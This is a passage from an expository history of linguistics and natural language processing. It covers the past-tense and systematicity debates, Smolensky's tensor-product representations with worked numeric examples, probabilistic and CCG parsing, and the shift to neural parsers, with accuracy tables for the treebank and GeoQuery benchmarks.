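Since a unit can only be on or off, the repeated triples add nothing, and the network represents the two words identically. But "slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and such swaps are common in the history of languages (English "bird" was once "brid"). The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn to copy it, though no human language forms words that way.

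Two of the objections concern more than the coding. First, "ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung", so a system needs information about which word it has been given as well as how it sounds. Second, the network has no way to represent "any verb stem, whatever it sounds like". A rule can add "-ed" to any stem, while the network depends on the new verb sharing enough features with the verbs in its training set. Pinker and Prince thought this was why it gave no output for "jump".

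Pinker and Prince also rejected the model as an account of how children learn verbs. Its errors began exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to about 80%. In recorded speech, they found that about half the verbs young children used were regular throughout, with no jump before the errors started. They also designed a simple rule-learner in which candidate rules compete and gain strength with each example. It would also overuse the regular ending for a while, so the dip in performance is poor evidence for networks over rules.

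Their alternative has two routes to the past tense, memory and a rule. Speakers memorize irregular forms, and a memorized form blocks the rule, which otherwise applies to every verb. As evidence that the routes are separate, they cited a study of 14 children in which mastery of irregular verbs depended mainly on age, and so presumably on how often a child had heard them. Mastery of regular verbs went with the average length of the child's sentences, a measure of grammatical development. Later experiments with invented verbs also fit this account. People readily made "splung" from "spling", which resembles "cling", but would not make "nust" from "nist". They added the regular ending as willingly to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip". In Pinker's later versions, the memory for irregular verbs works by association, much like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, so these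 versions combine the two approaches.

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. They thought the network's lasting effect was to turn research on language towards statistical patterns and how people learn them.

Most of the errors have since disappeared. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell gave the task to an encoder-decoder, a type of network then common in machine translation. One part takes in the sounds of the verb in order and another produces the answer sound by sound, so triples are unnecessary. The network learned nearly all of its several thousand training verbs, including irregular ones, and almost always gave the right form for regular verbs it had not seen. Kirov and Cotterell also reported that it treated invented verbs much as people do. But when Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater repeated the training several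 times in 2019, they found that the agreement with people changed from run to run. Even with all the runs combined, it was worse than that of an older rule-based model. A network without a built-in rule can therefore master the English past tense, which Pinker and Prince's strongest conclusions had made look unlikely, but it is still unclear whether people do it in the same way. A network that receives only sounds still cannot give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, because the two verbs sound the same.

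### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The journal issue that carried Pinker and Prince's critique also carried a more general one. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind, however well a particular network performed. Their main argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
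2. This is so because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
3. A neural network either has no such parts, or has them only because it implements a symbol system, in the way that a computer's circuits implement a program.
4. So neural networks are not an alternative to symbolic theories of thought. At most, they describe the hardware.

An older argument for symbols started from productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise because no real person has an unlimited capacity, and Rumelhart and McClelland did. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it relies only on short sentences that ordinary people understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with relying on a phrase book. A traveller can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without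 knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

Hardly anyone disputes that people are systematic with simple sentences like these, but Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the premise to animals and to inference. They were "prepared to bet" that no animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle without being able to learn the reverse. They also held that nobody infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" but fails to infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". The evidence on inference is more mixed. In experiments that Peter Wason began in the 1960s, most people failed to work out which cards could break a rule about vowels and even numbers. In later versions, most succeeded with a rule of the same logical form about beer and the legal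 drinking age. Human reasoning therefore depends on content more than we would expect if the mind were a pure symbol system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn only claimed that similar inferences go together "pretty generally", and a strong tendency also needs an explanation.

Their explanation is that the thoughts share parts. To show what happens without shared parts, they consider a code with one unit for John-as-lover, one for loving and one for the-girl-as-loved. A network with these units can represent that John loves the girl. To represent that the girl loves John, it needs two more units, the-girl-as-lover and John-as-loved, and it could have the first three without having these. This is a good objection to that code, which some connectionists had proposed.

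It is less clear that having parts is enough. Kenneth Aizawa and other philosophers objected that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Here is a formal grammar whose sentences are made of parts:

```
S       → Subject V Object
Subject → John
V       → loves
Object  → the girl
```

A grammar with "John" as its only subject, "loves" as its only verb and "the girl" as its only object allows "John loves the girl" and no other sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example shows systematicity because they assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to one category, the noun phrase, which can stand on either side of the verb. They could answer that real languages work this way, and they cite evidence that children never go through a stage with separate kinds of noun phrase for subjects and objects. But then much of the explanation lies in whatever makes learners prefer one shared category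 to two separate ones. That preference is an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some generalizations over others before seeing the data, and a neural network might have it too.

The premise about networks drew the most replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to represent structure in networks, so the dispute could not be about whether structure exists. The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the form of the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network would be systematic. Being a network therefore doesn't prevent systematicity, and they need a further reason why every systematic network must merely implement a symbol system. Chalmers thought they missed the possibility of other systematic networks because they paid too little attention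 to distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units stands for a thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that the difference between these and single-unit codes mattered little for their purposes.

### Who chased whom, in numbers

The most precise of the replies came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who published a general method for storing symbolic structures in vectors in 1990. The difficulty it solves is easy to see with the example that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Let each word be a vector of two invented numbers, with dogs = (1, 2), cats = (3, 1) and chase = (2, 2). As with averaging, adding up the words gives the same result for both sentences:

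```
dogs + chase + cats  =  (1+2+3, 2+2+1)  =  (6, 5)
cats + chase + dogs  =  (3+2+1, 1+2+2)  =  (6, 5)
```

Smolensky's solution is to give each position in the sentence, which he calls a role, a vector of its own. Let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, -1). To bind a word to a role, multiply each number of the word by each number of the role, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. The result is a small table, with one row for each number of the word and one column for each number of the role. The tables for all the words are then added up. The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can wait:

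```
dogs as subject   (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 1)   =    1   1

2   2

cats as object    (3, 1) ⊗ (1, -1)  =    3  -3

1  -1

dogs chase cats   sum of the two    =    4  -2

3   1

cats as subject   (3, 1) ⊗ (1, 1)   =    3   3

1   1

dogs as object    (1, 2) ⊗ (1, -1)  =    1  -1

2  -2

cats chase dogs   sum of the two    =    4   2

3  -1
```

The two sentences now have different representations, and it is possible to recover the words from them, which Smolensky calls unbinding. To find the subject of the first sentence, multiply each row of its table by the subject vector, number by number, and add up the products:

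```
row 1:   4 × 1  +  (-2) × 1  =  2
row 2:   3 × 1  +    1  × 1  =  4

(2, 4) divided by 2  =  (1, 2)  =  dogs
```

The division by 2 is needed because the subject vector multiplied by itself gives 1 + 1 = 2. "Cats" drops out because the subject vector multiplied by the object vector gives 1 - 1 = 0. The same steps on the second table give (6, 2), which halves to (3, 1), the vector for "cats".

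The verb needs a third role. As McCoy and colleagues note, unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a mixture of the others. With two numbers per role, only two roles can be independent. If the verb's role were (1, 0), for example, it would be half subject and half object, and reading out the subject would give (2, 3), which is "dogs" with half of "chase" mixed in. With three numbers per role, the whole sentence fits. Let subject = (1, 1, 0), object = (1, -1, 0) and verb = (0, 0, 1):

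```
dogs chase cats  =   4  -2   2
                     3   1   2
```

Exact representation requires tables that grow quickly as clauses are nested. A table's size is the length of the word vector times the length of the role vector. If word vectors have 300 numbers and the vectors for three roles have three numbers each, a table has 900 numbers. In "Mice know that dogs chase cats", the object is a clause that already takes up 900 numbers, and binding it to a role triples this to 2,700. Each further level of nesting triples the size again, and ten levels would take almost 18 million numbers. A parse tree in ordinary computer memory needs room only for the words and phrases in the sentence.

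Few sentences are nested nearly that deeply, and other methods use less space but are not exact. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta, 2026) uses a method descended from one that Tony Plate published in 1995. It represents every symbol as a square table of numbers, of fixed size and with an approximate inverse. It binds two symbols by multiplying their tables, so a bound pair is no larger than a single symbol. Multiplying by a symbol's inverse removes that symbol again but leaves some noise.

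Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. They argued that whenever somebody writes down chased(dog, cat), the symbol for the dog is physically there, and a process can find it and respond to it. The table for "dogs chase cats" contains the numbers 4, -2, 3 and 1, but not the pair (1, 2). In their view, the parts of a tensor product are only imaginary and can't cause anything.

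The toy example suggests that this objection is too strong. Changing the sign of every number in the second column turns the table for "dogs chase cats" into the table for "cats chase dogs". This works for any two nouns, because the sign change turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa. The operation respects the structure of the sentence without first extracting any words, and a network can carry it out with a few fixed weights.

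Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that networks can use tensor products but don't have to, and that a real explanation would show why minds must be systematic. This is correct, but it resembles the complaint that symbolic grammars can put "John" and "the girl" in one category but don't have to.

The remaining objection is that a network with tensor products only implements a symbol system. Smolensky denied this, arguing that the symbolic description is only approximately true of such networks and that the exact laws concern the numbers. His reply works better for crowded representations, where unbinding is noisy, than for the case above, where it is exact. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky and Chalmers do not refute their conclusion.

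How much the charge matters depends on the purpose. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory of the mind, so it mattered to them whether the symbols or the numbers explained it. Veres (2022), in *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, applies the same dilemma to language models that write computer code. If they have learned the grammar of the programming language, they only implement what people already knew, and if they haven't, they are mimics that explain nothing about it. But a network that learned a grammar from examples would still be a discovery about learning, which Veres allows would be the interesting part. Engineers who build neuro-symbolic systems want an implementation that keeps the exactness of symbols and can also learn.

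Smolensky had shown mathematically that vectors can hold structure, but not that a network would learn from data to store sentences this way. Evidence that networks do so came much later, when McCoy and colleagues found that tensor products closely approximate the internal vectors of several large language models.

### Networks that learned from sentences

Two experiments from around 1990 looked at what networks learn by themselves. In one, Chalmers tested whether a network could turn active sentences into passive ones without taking them apart. He made 125 active sentences from five names and five verbs and paired each with its passive form. For example, he paired "John love Michael" with "Michael is love by John".

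He used a recursive auto-associative memory, a network designed by Jordan Pollack, to turn each sentence into a single vector. The network takes in three vectors of 13 numbers each, passes them through a middle layer of 13 units, and learns to reproduce all three as output. The values in the middle layer must then contain enough information to rebuild the input, so they can serve as a code for the three vectors together. Because this code is the same length as a word vector, it can be fed back in as part of a larger phrase, which allows a tree of any shape to be encoded as 13 numbers.

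A second network then learned to map the code of an active sentence to the code of its passive counterpart. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, which revisits the experiment, reports that this network was correct on every sentence pair held out of its training. Like the sign change in the toy example, the network transforms the sentence without unpacking it into words, but here both the code and the operation were learned through training.

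The perfect score came from a test on sentences that the first network had already practised encoding. When Chalmers trained that network on only a random sample of the sentences, its ability to encode and decode the rest was limited, and this is the ability that systematicity is about. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this limit to the vectors that Chalmers had chosen for the words and reports 100% generalization with better ones. This shows that the design was capable of generalizing, but part of the solution came from the person who chose the vectors.

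The psychologist Jeffrey Elman gave his networks less help. His simple recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and is trained to predict the next word. At each step, the middle layer receives the new word and a copy of its own previous state, so its vector can carry information about everything read so far. In Elman's 1990 experiment, each word had its own input unit, so no two words started out more alike than any others. The training text was 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". After training, Elman averaged the middle-layer vectors for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns had separated from verbs, and among the nouns, words for living things had separated from words for objects, although Elman had not given the network any of these categories.

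Elman next used sentences with relative clauses. After "boys who Mary chases", the next verb has to be plural to agree with "boys", although the singular "Mary" and "chases" are closer to it. In his experiments, the network learned to predict a plural verb only when training began with simple sentences or when he restricted its memory at first. Unlike Woods's parser for the moon-rock questions, the network had no stack of unfinished phrases. It kept track of "boys" in the same vector as everything else, and its predictions became less reliable as the nesting grew deeper. Human readers have similar trouble, and Elman counted this in the network's favour.

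These experiments did not settle whether networks are systematic in the way people are. Somebody who has only heard "John saw a blicket" can immediately understand "The blicket saw John". To show the same ability, a network has to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. None of the best-known models, including Elman's and Chalmers's, clearly did this. In some cases the training sentences had probably included every word in every position, and in others the researchers' choice of word vectors had already made the words similar. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen models proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and finds it generally unclear whether they were. Researchers had no agreed test that controlled which combinations a network had already seen. The first widely used one, SCAN, appeared in 2018.

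## Grammars learned from data and the parsers that replaced them, 1988 to 2018

Researchers in speech recognition had an agreed test long before connectionists did, because anyone can count the words that a machine gets wrong. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek led a group that approached the task with Shannon's information theory. Given a recording, their programs searched for the sequence of words with the highest value of this product:

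```
P(words) × P(sound | words)
```

The second factor is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound. The first factor comes from a language model. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chaste the cat" sound identical, so only the language model can distinguish them. Word counts are enough to do this, since "dog chased" is far more common than "dog chaste". In the late 1980s the group applied the same idea to translation. They treated a French sentence as a distorted English one, and used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which English words correspond to which French ones.

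Neither system contained a grammar. Jelinek told a workshop in 1988 that "anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". The joke had some truth in it, but a speech recognizer only has to output the right words, so its success was weaker evidence about systems that have to work out what the words mean.

People who wrote grammars had weaker results. Cunningham, Gaizauskas and Wilks (1995), in *A General Architecture for Text Engineering (GATE)*, recall a large English grammar that one of them began in 1985. By 1987 it was perhaps the largest of its type and looked almost complete on inspection. Yet it produced a single full analysis for almost no sentence picked at random from a newspaper. They suspected that other large grammars of the time did no better, but researchers seldom published such results.

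Shared tests made failures like this harder to overlook. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which the US government supported, every team's system had to extract the same kinds of facts from the same unseen news articles, and human analysts supplied the correct answers. Cunningham and colleagues thought that linking money to scores had made researchers willing to use whatever worked, even where they had theoretical reasons to do something else. They also saw a drawback in all the teams concentrating on one set of tasks.

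Parsing researchers shared a test drawn from the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. By convention, they trained their parsers on about 40,000 sentences from these articles and tested them on another 2,416. They could also count how often each construction occurs in the treebank and use the counts to rank the trees that a grammar allows.

### Choosing between two trees

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives every rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules with the same left side add up to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. A program can estimate them by counting. If a treebank contains 1,000 verb phrases, and 300 of them consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, then the rule VP → VP PP gets 0.3. With invented numbers, a grammar for "saw the man with the telescope" might be:

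```
VP → V NP    0.7        V   → saw         1.0
VP → VP PP   0.3        Det → the         1.0
NP → Det N   0.8        N   → man         0.5
NP → NP PP   0.2        N   → telescope   0.5
PP → P NP    1.0        P   → with        1.0
```

The phrase has two trees. In the first, someone uses the telescope to see the man. In the second, the man has the telescope. Leaving out the rules with probability 1, the products are:

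```
[saw the man] [with the telescope]    0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5  =  0.0336
saw [the man with the telescope]      0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5  =  0.0224
```

The two trees differ in only one rule. The first uses VP → VP PP, with probability 0.3, where the second uses NP → NP PP, with probability 0.2. The probabilities of the shared rules cancel, so the first tree is 1.5 times as probable as the second.

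A long sentence can have far too many trees to list. The CKY algorithm, which takes its name from John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger, finds the most probable one without listing them. It needs rules with either two symbols or a single word on the right, and any context-free grammar can be rewritten in nearly this form. It has four steps:

1. For each word, store its possible categories and their probabilities.
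2. Take every run of two words, then every run of three, and so on up to the whole sentence. Try each way of splitting the run into two parts. If the parts have categories B and C, and the grammar has a rule A → B C, multiply the probability of the rule by the stored probabilities of the parts.
3. For each category of each run, keep only the highest product and a note of the split that produced it.
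4. Starting from the whole sentence, follow the notes back down to recover the tree.

For the telescope example, the stored results for runs of more than one word are:

```
the man                           NP   0.8 × 1 × 0.5      =  0.4
the telescope                     NP   0.8 × 1 × 0.5      =  0.4
saw the man                       VP   0.7 × 1 × 0.4      =  0.28
with the telescope                PP   1 × 1 × 0.4        =  0.4
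the man with the telescope        NP   0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4    =  0.032
saw the man with the telescope    VP   0.7 × 1 × 0.032    =  0.0224
                                  VP   0.3 × 0.28 × 0.4   =  0.0336  (kept)
```

The lower product can be safely discarded because any larger tree would multiply both products by the same numbers, so the lower one could never exceed the higher. A sentence of 20 words has 210 runs and 1,330 ways to split them, which is very little work for a computer. Doubling the sentence's length multiplies the number of splits by about eight.

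In *Tree-bank Grammars* (1996), Charniak found that a grammar read straight off a treebank, which most researchers expected to perform badly, did better than every other parser that ignored the words and worked only from tags such as "noun" and "verb". But those parsers were not very accurate. Koller (2018), in *Advanced PCFG models*, puts the F1 of a plain treebank grammar in the low 70s and attributes this to the assumption that each rule applies independently of everything around it. In English, subjects are pronouns much more often than objects are, but a plain treebank grammar has a single set of probabilities for all noun phrases.

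The toy grammar has the same problem with words. In "saw the roof of the house", it would also score attachment to the verb higher, by 3 to 2, although "of the house" belongs with "roof".

### Head words

The remedy was to make the probabilities depend on particular words. Most phrases have a head, the word that largely determines how the phrase behaves, such as "roof" in "the roof of the house" or "bought" in "bought shares". *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (Collins, 1996) described a parser that estimated from the treebank how likely one head word was to modify another, taking distance and punctuation into account. When simple noun phrases were counted as single words, 74% of the links between a word and its modifier joined neighbours, and 94% did not cross a verb.

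Collins's parser reached a precision and recall of about 85%. When Collins removed only the information about particular words, the figure dropped to about 76%.

A year later, Collins, in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, built head words into the grammar itself. A rule for "Last week Marks bought Brooks" now has the form S(bought) → NP(week) NP(Marks) VP(bought). A treebank will hardly ever contain exactly that rule, so its probability can't come from counting it. The model breaks it into smaller choices, working outwards from the head:

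```
  P(the head child is VP     | S, bought)
× P(NP(Marks) on the left    | S, VP, bought)
× P(NP(week) on the left     | S, VP, bought)
× P(stop on the left         | S, VP, bought)
× P(stop on the right        | S, VP, bought)
```

Where even these counts are too small, the parser mixes in counts based on the tag of the head word instead of the word. Because the first version makes its choices separately, it can give a verb two subjects. A second version prevents this by first choosing which subjects and objects the verb requires and then generating exactly those. The final system, which also handled relative clauses such as "the store which Marks bought", had a precision of 88.1% and a recall of 87.5%.

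Charniak's 2000 parser averaged 89.5%. According to *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007), the parser used a richer set of features than Collins's models. In 2006 Slav Petrov and colleagues at Berkeley reached an F1 of 90.4 with a program that learned to split categories such as NP into subtypes.

Head words solve the problem with "roof", because a parser can learn that "of" usually modifies nouns, but they only partly solve the problem with "telescope". In Collins's models the head of "with the telescope" is "with", so where the parser attaches the phrase doesn't depend on "telescope". It would attach "with the beard" the same way in "saw the man with the beard", even though that phrase describes the man.

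### Categories that carry meanings

A treebank parser produces trees, and a separate component has to turn them into meanings. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which the linguist Mark Steedman developed, builds the tree and the meaning together. Its basic categories include NP (noun phrase) and S (sentence), and other categories specify what a word must combine with. A/B becomes an A when a B follows it, and A\B becomes an A when a B comes before it. "Slept" is S\NP because it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left. "Chased" is (S\NP)/NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its right to form an S\NP.

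Each category comes with a meaning, and whenever two categories combine, one meaning becomes the argument of the other. Zettlemoyer and Collins, in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (2005), illustrate this with "Utah borders Idaho":

```
Utah       NP           utah
borders    (S\NP)/NP    λx.λy.borders(y, x)
Idaho      NP           idaho

borders Idaho           S\NP    (λx.λy.borders(y, x))(idaho)  =  λy.borders(y, idaho)
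Utah borders Idaho      S       (λy.borders(y, idaho))(utah)  =  borders(utah, idaho)
```

The context-free grammar for "The dog chased the cat" needed separate rules for sentences and verb phrases. Here the two general patterns, A/B followed by B and B followed by A\B, replace both rules. A few more patterns give categories to fragments that are not ordinary phrases. For example, "Utah borders" can have the category S/NP, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right, and the meaning λx.borders(utah, x). This is useful for questions and relative clauses such as "the state that Utah borders". It also gives "Utah borders Idaho" a second derivation, which leads to the same formula.

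### Learning a grammar from questions

In CCG, most of the work of writing a grammar is writing the dictionary. Zettlemoyer and Collins showed that a program can learn much of the dictionary from questions paired with their logical forms. They used GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography. One example pairs "What states border Texas" with λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas). The examples didn't include parse trees or show which words corresponded to which parts of the logical form.

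For each example, the program first generates far more dictionary entries than it needs. It uses a set of rules to derive possible categories from the formula. A constant such as utah might be the meaning of an NP, and a two-place predicate such as "borders" might be the meaning of a transitive verb. The program then pairs every run of consecutive words in the sentence with each category. "Utah borders Idaho" yields about three dozen candidate entries, most of them wrong, such as one that treats "borders" as a name for Idaho.

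Some absurd parses give the correct formula, so checking the formula does not remove them. "Utah borders Idaho" would still produce borders(utah, idaho) if "Utah" meant idaho, "Idaho" meant utah and "borders" had its two positions reversed. The program therefore starts with a small dictionary of place names from the database and general words such as "what". Entries in this dictionary begin with a weight of 0.1 and all others with 0.01, so the sensible parse scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21 and the scrambled one 0.03.

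The program then alternates between two steps. First it parses every training question and keeps only the entries from the highest-scoring parse that gives the correct formula. Next it adjusts the weights to make the correct formulas more probable. This reduced the candidates per question from about 394 to 5 on average.

The weights define probabilities through what statisticians call a log-linear model. For a sentence S, a logical form L and a parse T:

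```
P(L, T | S)  =  e^score(L, T, S)  /  (sum of e^score over all parses of S)

score(L, T, S)  =  sum of the weights of the dictionary entries in T
```

Suppose "New York" has an entry for the state with weight 2.0 and one for the city with weight 1.2. If a question has two parses that differ only in this entry, the other weights cancel and the parse with the state entry has probability e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2), or 69%. The program finds the probability of a logical form by adding up the probabilities of all the parses that lead to it.

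Zettlemoyer and Collins trained on 600 questions and tested on the other 280. With only entirely correct formulas counted as right, precision was 96.25% and recall 79.29%. The program got 222 questions right and about nine wrong, and gave no formula for the remaining 50 or so. An earlier system called COCKTAIL had almost the same recall, 79.40%, but a precision of only 89.92%. COCKTAIL also started with a much fuller dictionary, in which someone had already paired "borders" with its predicate. The comparison was much the same on a second set of questions, about job listings.

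The learned entries are easy to read, and the failures are easy to trace. "The largest" became a phrase that takes a noun on its right and picks out the member of the noun's set with the greatest size. The program could not parse, for example, "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because its rules never proposed a category for "run" that could combine with "through" at the front of the sentence.

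People wrote the general form of this system's grammar, and the system learned the words and preferences from data. Later systems copied this way of joining symbols to learning, although this one had no neural network and so isn't strictly neuro-symbolic. It was more precise than its predecessor and needed less hand-written knowledge, but only on narrow databases where every question had a formula. Later CCG parsers raised accuracy on GeoQuery to 86.1% in 2007 and 89.0% in 2013.

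### Trees written as text

Before 2014, neural networks mostly had supporting roles in parsing. *Using single layer networks for discrete, sequential data* (Lyon and Frank, 1997) describes a hybrid system for finding the subject of a sentence. Hand-written rules eliminated most of the places where the subject could begin and end, leaving about three candidates per sentence in technical manuals. A small network then chose among them, and its choice was right for over 90% of sentences.

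Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, gave a network the whole job. Their parser treats a tree as a string of symbols and translates the sentence into it, as if from English into French. The tree for "The dog chased the cat" becomes:

```
(S (NP XX XX )NP (VP XX (NP XX XX )NP )VP )S
```

Each XX stands for the next word. The network is an encoder-decoder, like Kirov and Cotterell's later past-tense network. It has no list of rules and no procedure for combining phrases. Both the encoder and the decoder are LSTMs, which are recurrent networks like Elman's with extra controls over what they carry from one word to the next.

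Trained on only the 40,000 treebank sentences, this design had an F1 score below 70. Adding attention, which let the network draw on particular words while writing each symbol, raised the score to 88.3, slightly better than Collins's grammar of 1997 but worse than the Berkeley parser. Vinyals and colleagues had two older parsers analyse sentences from news websites and kept about 11 million on which both produced the same tree. Training on these raised the score to 92.5, a record at the time.

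The network's record therefore depended a good deal on the parsers it beat. One of them, a version of the Berkeley parser, is built around a context-free grammar, so the network learned partly from a grammar, through that parser's output. On text other than news, the network also had no advantage over a Berkeley parser trained on a large machine-parsed collection. The network scored 84.6 on web text and 95.7 on questions, and the Berkeley parser scored 84.8 and 96.2.

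*Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018) dropped the grammar but kept the search for the best tree. A transformer produces a vector for each word in the sentence. A small network then uses the vectors at the edges of each run of words to score every label the run might have, such as NP or VP. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of its phrases, and a search much like CKY finds the highest-scoring tree. In training, the correct tree has to outscore every other tree by a margin that grows with the number of wrong phrases in the other tree.

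The two trees for "saw the man with the telescope" have the same phrases except for one. One tree has the verb phrase "saw the man", and the other has the noun phrase "the man with the telescope". The parser chooses the tree in which this phrase scores higher. In the toy grammar, the choice depended on two fixed numbers, 0.3 and 0.2. Here the network computes each score from vectors that can carry information from the whole sentence, so replacing "telescope" with "beard" can reverse the choice.

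This parser reached 93.55 when trained only on the treebank. With word vectors from ELMo, a language model trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, it reached 95.13. On the data used for development, ELMo contributed 1.6 points, while replacing an LSTM with a transformer had contributed about 0.4. Most of the scores in this history were for the same 2,416 sentences:

| Parser | F1 on the treebank test |
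|---|---|
| Plain treebank grammar, tags only | low 70s |
| Grammar with head words, 1997 | 87.8 |
| Berkeley grammar with learned subtypes, 2006 | 90.4 |
| Tree as text, treebank only, 2014 | 88.3 |
| Tree as text, 11 million machine-parsed sentences, 2014 | 92.5 |
| Scored phrases, treebank only, 2018 | 93.55 |
| Scored phrases with language-model vectors, 2018 | 95.13 |

Kitaev and Klein's parser also beat the best published results in eight of nine other languages. The exception was Swedish, where an older combination of several grammars still scored higher. Other neural parsers of these years generated a sentence's words and its tree together, an approach that later led to language models such as Transformer Grammars.

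### Formulas written as text

Neural systems also replaced grammars in semantic parsing, though they had a harder time matching the grammars' accuracy. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, trained an encoder-decoder to write the logical form of a question symbol by symbol. This model got 84.6% of the GeoQuery test right, less than the CCG parsers of the previous decade. A decoder that writes a string has to keep track of which brackets it has opened. Their second version writes the outermost level of the formula first, with placeholders for the parts inside brackets, and then fills in each placeholder. That raised accuracy to 87.1%. The gain was smaller on ATIS, a set of flight queries, where formulas have little nesting.

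These systems still needed some hand-work, though less than the grammars. About 92% of the city names in GeoQuery occur fewer than four times in the training data, too rarely for a network to learn them. Dong and Lapata therefore replaced names and numbers with labels for their types before training and put the originals back afterwards. Without this step, the first version's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%.

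Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, brought back a grammar to produce training examples for a neural network. Their program turns pairs of questions and formulas into rules that generate a question and its formula together. From "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?", with their formulas, it can produce a question about the highest mountain in Texas and the matching formula. It can also replace a name with a whole phrase or join two questions into one. Some results are strange English, but the grammar only has to pair the words with the right formula. The network learns from both the original and the generated examples and handles the rest of the language.

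On GeoQuery, this raised the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 89.3%. On ATIS, it rose from 76.3% to 83.3%, still below the 84.6% that a CCG parser reached in 2007. Adding longer examples generally helped more than adding new ones of the same length, even though the test questions were short.

| System | Correct on GeoQuery |
|---|---|
| CCG with a learned dictionary, 2005 | 79.3% |
| CCG, 2007 | 86.1% |
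| CCG, 2013 | 89.0% (answers) |
| Formula as a string, 2016 | 84.6% |
| Formula as a tree, 2016 | 87.1% |
| String, with copying of names, 2016 | 85.0% (answers) |
| The same, with grammar-generated examples, 2016 | 89.3% (answers) |

The figures marked "answers" count a formula as correct if it returns the right answer, which is a slightly more lenient standard. On a test of 280 questions, one percentage point is fewer than three questions, so the best systems of the two kinds were about equal. Networks were still the more practical choice, because the same design worked on several databases with different formal languages and needed very little new engineering. The results also show that a grammar could help a network without being part of it. How well such networks handle combinations missing from their training data became a separate research topic from 2018.

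### Brackets and derivations

A CKY parser can produce only trees that its grammar allows, but a network that writes symbols has no such limit. The parser of Vinyals and colleagues produced trees with unbalanced brackets for 25 of 1,700 sentences, or 1.5%, when trained on the treebank alone, and for 14 with the larger training set. They repaired these trees by adding brackets at the beginning or the end. Jia and Liang likewise added missing brackets to formulas, and on GeoQuery they skipped any formula that caused an error when the database program ran it. These simple repairs make the output usable but don't ensure that it is correct.

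The search that Kitaev and Klein used restores part of the guarantee, because its output is always a proper tree with every bracket in place. But no rule restricts which phrases can go inside which, so the tree may contain combinations that linguists would reject. The parser's F1 was above 95, so this rarely mattered for accuracy.

The loss was more serious for meaning, because nobody can check how a network produced a formula step by step, as they can with the CCG derivation of "Utah borders Idaho". Dong and Lapata found that their network sometimes ignored words in the question, particularly when it was long, and a formula that leaves out a condition can look normal. The network's attention weights often link a word to the matching part of the formula, which gives some idea of where the output came from, but they don't show how the network put the formula together.

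The older system was also better at giving no answer instead of a wrong one. In 2005 the CCG parser produced a wrong formula for about 3% of the GeoQuery questions and no formula for about 18%. A network that writes a formula for every question and gets 84.6% right produces a wrong or unusable one for the other 15.4%. Someone who relies on a database may well prefer the parser, despite its lower overall score.

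A parser could use a neural network and still keep the derivations. Many CCG parsers rely on supertagging, in which a statistical model chooses each word's category from its context. The grammar's rules then combine the categories. In the 2010s, neural networks replaced earlier models for choosing the categories. They can assign categories to words that never occurred in training, so the dictionary no longer has to list every word.

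Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, ran an existing CCG parser on 2,922 sentences written by four large language models and obtained derivations with logical forms for 97.7% of them. This coverage is far better than the grammars of the 1980s achieved on newspaper text, but it doesn't show that each logical form captures the intended meaning. The parser also reconstructs the derivation afterward, since the language model wrote the sentence without using it.

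## Neural language models that build syntax trees, 2011 to 2026

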